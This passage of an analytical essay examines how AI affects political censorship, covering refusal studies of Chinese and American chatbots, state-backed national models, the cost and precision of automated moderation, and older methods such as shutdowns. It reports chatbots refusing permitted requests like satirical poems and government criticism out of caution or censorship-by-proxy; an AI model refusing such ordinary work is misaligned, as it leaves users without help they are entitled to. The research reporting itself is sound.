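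Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request supported the government and whether it asked for help organising other people. The Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests to organise and 33 percent of those that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54 percent of requests to organise even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

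The chatbots were stricter than that research suggests, since they also refused 42 percent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. Confusion was not the reason, because when Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models to classify the requests, the three that completed the task correctly labelled 95 percent of such criticism as non-mobilising. One plausible explanation is that a company fears the penalty for a forbidden answer more than the consequences of a needless refusal, much as a platform in India might. The standard's 5 percent limit on refusing acceptable questions gives companies a reason to refuse less, but the authorities may not enforce it.

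The experiment does not show where in the system the refusals arise. The small open-weight models also refused more when the request concerned China, which suggests that some of the effect comes from the weights. For the hosted models, however, Liu and colleagues counted as refusals any blocks by a provider's filter, such as an error message from Qwen.

In Chinese, the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about a foreign country was about 20 percentage points, 42 points smaller than in English. This was partly because the Chinese models deflected more often, for instance by sending the user to official channels without openly refusing. They deflected in 23 percent of their Chinese answers and 2 percent of their English ones. Counting deflections as refusals widened the gap, but it remained smaller than in English. This result is in tension with Pan and Xu's finding of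 more refusals in Chinese, though Pan and Xu asked for facts, while Liu and colleagues asked for help with political activity.

The evidence here suggests that Chinese models are especially unwilling to help with politics in China, but it gives little support to the broader claim that they are especially unwilling to discuss politics in general. Liu and colleagues compared harmful political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political requests, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it vanished when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

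### The Oversight Board's test

The American models in that experiment refused nearly a quarter of the requests about China and none of the same requests about a democracy. In 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, found a similar pattern across more countries. Suzor writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that the Board asked ten commercial models for satirical poems and protest flyers criticising governments and their leaders. The models came from DeepSeek and five American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

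The models refused 34 percent of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, and 14 percent of those about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Board chose the first five as restrictive countries because they enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and confirmed the choice with Freedom House's ratings. It sent the requests from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States, so none came from a country whose laws they might have broken.

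Some models said that criticising certain authorities might be illegal. Others cited a policy against criticising any world leader and then readily criticised the leader of a free country. When the Board asked for opinions instead, it found no significant difference in refusal rates between restrictive and free countries, but the models were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive ones, usually citing the danger.

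That concern is reasonable, since a flyer can get someone arrested in Cambodia and a chatbot may not know where its user lives. But it is a weak reason to refuse a satirical poem to someone in Australia. Suzor says the Board does not know the cause, and that careless testing by the companies could explain many of the results. Suzor's figures combine all ten models, so they don't show how much DeepSeek contributed. Liu and colleagues' results make it unlikely that DeepSeek alone showed this pattern.

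This means that Freedom House's focus on authoritarian states and the companies they can command is too narrow. A speech law in Thailand may affect what an American chatbot will write for an Australian, even if no Thai official has contacted the company. Counting laws that require automated moderation would not reveal this. Suzor calls it potential "censorship-by-proxy" and wants companies to test for it and to disclose when legal restrictions or government pressure have probably influenced an answer. The user gets the same refusal if the cause is clumsy caution, though "censorship" may then be too strong a word.

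### State-backed national AI

By 2025, Vesteinsson and Baker were also worried about governments funding their own models. Many governments now pursue "AI sovereignty", meaning significant control over the AI systems, data and computing infrastructure their countries use. Freedom House accepts that their economic and security reasons are understandable, and that a model that handles local languages well could serve people whom foreign companies neglect. But it fears that under a repressive government, such a model will censor criticism or marginalise minorities.

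Thailand, for example, heavily censors criticism of the monarchy. In early 2025 its national science agency released Pathumma, a model trained to "understand Thai context and culture". Freedom House sees a risk that the state will treat its own censorship as part of that culture. In June 2025 Russia and Belarus announced a plan for AI built on "fundamental and traditional values", language they also use to justify cutting people off from the global internet. A scientist on Iran's national AI platform said it would work even if the country disconnected entirely. The hopeful argument of 2023 would then fail, because people would have no foreign chatbot to ask.

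These are mostly warnings about what could happen, and Freedom House does not report tests of the models. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* provides some evidence from Russia. It found that the Russian chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer questions in Russian about political figures. But YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, which suggests that Russian political sensitivities do not fully explain the refusals.

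Freedom House distinguishes democratic programmes from repressive ones by their safeguards. Brazil announced a $4 billion plan in 2024, with about $1 billion for state-owned technology firms, and India is supporting research into open-source models for its many languages. Civil society groups in both countries have asked for protections for users' rights. These would need to cover the models a programme builds on as well as government orders. Pan and Xu warn that developers outside China can unintentionally spread its censorship by building on Chinese models, and they cite concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists that runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Using an American model would not guarantee avoiding the problem either, given how the American models responded to requests about China.

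## Whether AI makes censorship cheaper, more precise and less visible

Freedom House built on the count of 22 countries whose governments push platforms to automate censorship with an argument about what those governments gain. It wrote in 2023 that AI could make digital repression "easier, faster, cheaper, and more effective", and that governments could now censor more precisely, with less chance of detection and less public backlash. But its chapter on censorship gives no figures for cost, accuracy, or how often people notice that a post has been removed.

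Making censorship cheaper can also make it less precise and more visible. A platform can save money by letting software delete posts without human review, but it will then delete more innocent posts, and more people will notice.

### What software saves, and who pays

Human review costs about as much for the millionth post as for the first, while software is expensive to develop but costs very little for each additional post it reviews.

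Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) looked at 100 Chinese job advertisements for content reviewers in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. The most common salary was between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). If a reviewer earns 4,500 yuan a month and checks 1,000 posts a day, 22 days a month, each post costs about 0.2 yuan, or three American cents, to review. Reviewing 10 million posts would then cost about 2 million yuan and take 10,000 working days. The figure of 1,000 posts a day is a guess, and Ryan and colleagues give no price per post for software, but software would have to be very expensive to cost more than human reviewers.

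Most of that saving goes to the platform, because it was already paying for the censorship. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) reports that some Chinese firms employ thousands or even tens of thousands of people at their own cost to meet their legal duty to censor. Censorship is therefore cheap for a government mainly because the law makes companies pay for it. Software matters to the government because it lets companies obey rules they could never afford to follow by hand.

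This matters most for small companies. Ryan and colleagues describe how the legal duty to censor created a market in China, where Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to firms that could not build their own. Baidu's system screens text, images, audio, video and live streams. It blocks a post, limits its spread or queues it for human review, depending on how likely the post is to break the rules. Much of this information comes from the companies' own product descriptions, and they have a strong incentive to exaggerate how well their tools work.

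There is also some direct evidence that language models now sort political material. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found a large dataset on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) puts it at 133,000 pieces of content and 300 gigabytes. Each article came with an instruction for a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator" and sort the article into one of 38 categories. Military affairs, social developments and current affairs had the highest priority. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, said a model trained on such instructions would make state control of information much more efficient and granular.

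The leak is weaker evidence of censorship than it sounds. The instruction is to assign a category, not to decide on removal, and its stated purpose is "public opinion monitoring", an industry that tracks online discussion for officials and companies. China Media Project, which analysed a small part of the data, could not confirm that Baidu had created it or that regulators had asked for it. But a government that wants to suppress a story has to find it first, and the leak suggests that someone in China was preparing to use a language model for that step.

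In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), the exiled Hong Kong activist Nathan Law says it is unclear whether AI has significantly reduced the cost of what China calls "stability maintenance". He cites a Taiwanese estimate of 1.33 trillion yuan for 2019, more than China's official military budget. That figure covers public security in general, so even a large fall in the cost of moderation might not be noticeable in it. Companies may also spend their savings on checking more content. For example, Tencent's tools can screen workplace group chats and staff announcements, which few companies would pay people to read.

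People are still part of the system. Ryan and colleagues found that employers still wanted reviewers with "political acumen", and that many job advertisements asked reviewers to report the software's mistakes so engineers could improve it. More than 3,000 Chinese recruitment firms were supplying censorship staff in 2025. Ryan and colleagues expect better technology to reduce the reliance on people, and language models have improved a lot since those advertisements appeared.

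The savings are smallest in languages with few speakers. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, too few to give companies much commercial reason to build good models in their languages. DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly, so the state is paying to develop better ones, partly through a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that builds models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean and uses them to analyse public opinion.

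### Why an accurate classifier can still be wrong most of the time

Whether automated censorship is precise depends on the alternative. Blocking YouTube to suppress one documentary cuts people off from every other video on the site. Removing individual posts is more precise, even if the software makes many mistakes. Freedom House seems to have this comparison in mind, since it contrasts AI with "blunt censorship".

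But software can do very badly when measured by the share of removed posts that broke the rules. Suppose people write 10 million posts, and 0.1 percent of them, or 10,000, contain something the government has banned. A classifier catches 95 percent of the banned posts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It removes 9,500 banned posts and 99,900 others, so only about 9 percent of what it removes was banned. It still judges 99 percent of all posts correctly, but overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a program that removed nothing would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

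The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The table shows the result when one number changes at a time, with the 10 million posts and the 95 percent catch rate held fixed.

| Share of posts that are banned | Share of allowed posts wrongly flagged | Banned posts removed | Allowed posts removed | Share of removals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9,500 | 99,900 | 9% |
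| 10% | 1% | 950,000 | 90,000 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 9,500 | 999 | 90% |

A classifier that is precise when a government bans a tenth of what people write is therefore very imprecise when the banned material is rare.

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) apply this arithmetic to the search for dissidents. In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and flags thousands of innocent people. A ruler can make the system less sensitive, but then it misses more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI cannot remove it.

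They are right that the choice remains, but better AI can make both kinds of error rarer, and the last row of the table shows how much difference that makes. They also accept that AI can filter content with predictable cues, and copies of a known video are among the most predictable content. The dilemma is also weaker for posts than for arrests. Losing a post about football is annoying, but being detained by mistake is a serious grievance, so a censor can probably get away with many more errors than a secret policeman can.

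A platform can also have people check whatever the software flags. In the first example, reviewers would read 109,400 posts instead of 10 million, which would take about 109 working days instead of 10,000 at the pace assumed earlier. The platform would keep nearly all of its savings and could spare most of the innocent posts, though the 500 banned posts that the classifier missed would stay up. Automated censorship can therefore be cheap and fairly precise if there is time for the review, but a deadline like India's three hours leaves very little.

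Error rates can also be much higher for some people than the average. Freedom House warned that automated systems flag posts excessively or inconsistently, especially in slang and in languages other than English. The Chinese job advertisements suggest a similar weakness, since companies still want people to interpret satire and coded speech.

Eddie Yang, a political scientist, argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression makes censorship software worse. People who fear punishment keep quiet or write in code, so developers have fewer examples of open dissent to train a classifier on. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". In an experiment with data on Chinese censorship, Yang found that the software became less accurate as existing censorship and repression increased. Accuracy fell further during crises, when people reveal what they really think, according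 to Yang's summary, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). More data did not easily fix the problem, although material from freer countries could help. Law is more doubtful about foreign material, because the coded language on Weibo or WeChat may look nothing like posts on X.

Newer language models may have weakened this limit, because they can work from a written description of what to look for, like the one in the leaked instruction, instead of many labelled examples. Most of the Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested could already recognise criticism that did not try to organise anyone. But unlike people trying to get past a censor, the researchers wrote their requests plainly. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang argues that changes to algorithms, computing power or the volume of data cannot solve the problem.

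### Whether people notice

An undemocratic ruler benefits from controlling the internet but risks angering the public by doing so. Freedom House calls this the digital dictator's dilemma and suggests that automated moderation may ease it by masking the state's role. People who use a website notice when a government blocks it and can guess who is responsible. If a platform removes a post instead, the author may notice, but most of the people who would have read it won't, and any notification the author gets comes from the company.

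*How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), a study by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts of China's 2014 block of Instagram, supports part of this. It used data on millions of actions by social media users. The government blocked Instagram on 29 September, the third day of sit-in protests in Hong Kong, when photographs of the protests were on the site. In an interview about the study, the Open Technology Fund reported that the block reduced Instagram use overall. But many people installed software to get round it, and that software also let them reach Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years. According to Lantern, a digest of research on censorship, the study found that 53 percent of previously active users kept using Instagram, and that the number of new Twitter accounts from mainland China rose by more than 600 percent on the day of the block. Some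 users who had shown no interest in politics then began to discuss the protests.

So open blocking can hurt a government politically, though not quite in the way the dilemma predicts. Hobbs and Roberts argue that people wanted Instagram back, whether or not they were angry at the government, and the tool that restored it also opened the rest of the blocked internet. They think this is most likely when a government tightens censorship suddenly and bluntly. Software that deletes single posts would presumably avoid the effect because it takes away nothing that people use every day, but the study did not compare the block with quiet removals. The government may also have considered the block a success, since nearly half of Instagram's active users gave up the app.

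Law describes a case of less visible censorship. In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about it, which the colleague never received. The message vanished from the sender's phone but stayed visible in the desktop app, so someone who looked only there would have had no reason to suspect anything. But this sender noticed and posted about it on X, where another user reported that the same phrase had disappeared in a test.

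Demoting a post is harder to detect than deleting it. Ryan and colleagues describe Chinese platforms pushing sensitive posts down the search results or showing them to only a few people. The person who posted sees only that nobody read the post, and most people's posts usually go unread anyway. Demotion is the best example in support of Freedom House's claim about visibility, but because it is hard to detect, it is also very difficult to measure.

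Automated removal in India has been much more conspicuous, since blocked copies carry a notice and the hidden birthday greetings ended up in court. In the worked example, the classifier would remove innocent posts by 99,900 people, about ten for every banned post it removed. Errors on that scale make censorship hard to hide, because all those people have a reason to ask why their posts disappeared.

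Some rulers may not want to hide the software. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that authoritarian governments gain from exaggerating what their AI can do, because people censor themselves when they believe a machine is watching them. They call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking. The bluff works only if people know about the system, so a government that relies on it gives up some of the benefits of secrecy.

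### Why governments still block, shut down and arrest

Freedom House avoided claiming that AI had replaced older methods. In the year to May 2023, governments in a record 41 of the 70 countries blocked websites with political, social or religious content. Authorities restricted internet connections in at least 16 countries, and people in 55 faced legal consequences for what they expressed online.

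One reason is that filters perform worst in a crisis, when governments most need them. Iran had a technically advanced censorship system, but the protests that began in September 2022 overwhelmed it and the authorities cut off service. In China that November, a deadly fire in Urumqi set off protests against COVID restrictions. People held up blank sheets of paper and used hashtags such as "A4" and "white paper exercise", which censors would have had little reason to filter a week earlier. Vesteinsson told Hendrix (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool of Repression*, that the censors could not cope with the volume of posts or the coded references. They later caught up, but the protests had helped push the government into a rare national change of policy. Neither Vesteinsson nor the 2023 essay separates the failures of software from those of the people working with it, though Yang's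 results suggest that software does perform worse in a crisis.

In the same interview, Funk said that AI filters "can't keep up" with mass outpourings of dissent. Vesteinsson added that it is "a lot easier to lock up protestors" than to tell platforms how to adjust their moderation algorithms during a crisis. Arrests also frighten the author and everyone who knows them, which even better filters cannot do.

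Governments still relied heavily on older methods in 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, Iranian authorities cut most of the population off from the internet for 88 days, Vesteinsson said in Hendrix (2026), *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*. It was the longest national shutdown *Freedom on the Net* had recorded. Turkey routinely arrests and imprisons people for what they write online, particularly about President Erdoğan. Mexican authorities arrested two online journalists under a law on AI-generated images and voices, even though the law exempts journalism, according to Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*.

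Iran's 2026 shutdown doesn't prove that automated censorship fails, even though AI had improved enormously since the 2022 shutdown. A filter is only useful to a government that can make a platform run it. China can, because its people mostly use Chinese services. Iran has far less power over American companies, and it had already blocked Instagram and WhatsApp in 2022. A wartime government may also want to stop private communication altogether, which a filter for public posts wouldn't do.

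Governments can also use blocking to get platforms to automate moderation. In July and August 2022, Indonesia restricted access to Yahoo, PayPal and the gaming platform Steam to make them comply with its removal rules. Vietnam threatens to block platforms for the same purpose. Blocking and automated moderation could therefore spread together, and a high number of blocked websites is not good evidence that filters have failed.

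The governments of Iran and Russia are trying to move people onto services they control. Vesteinsson reports that Iran has reorganised its internet so that only a privileged few can reach global platforms. Russia has a list of approved sites that stay online during shutdowns, including Max, a new messaging app that Freedom House describes as loaded with surveillance features. If enough people switch, these governments will no longer have to bargain with foreign companies over what to remove, and they will be able to impose the kind of filtering that WeChat users already face much more easily.
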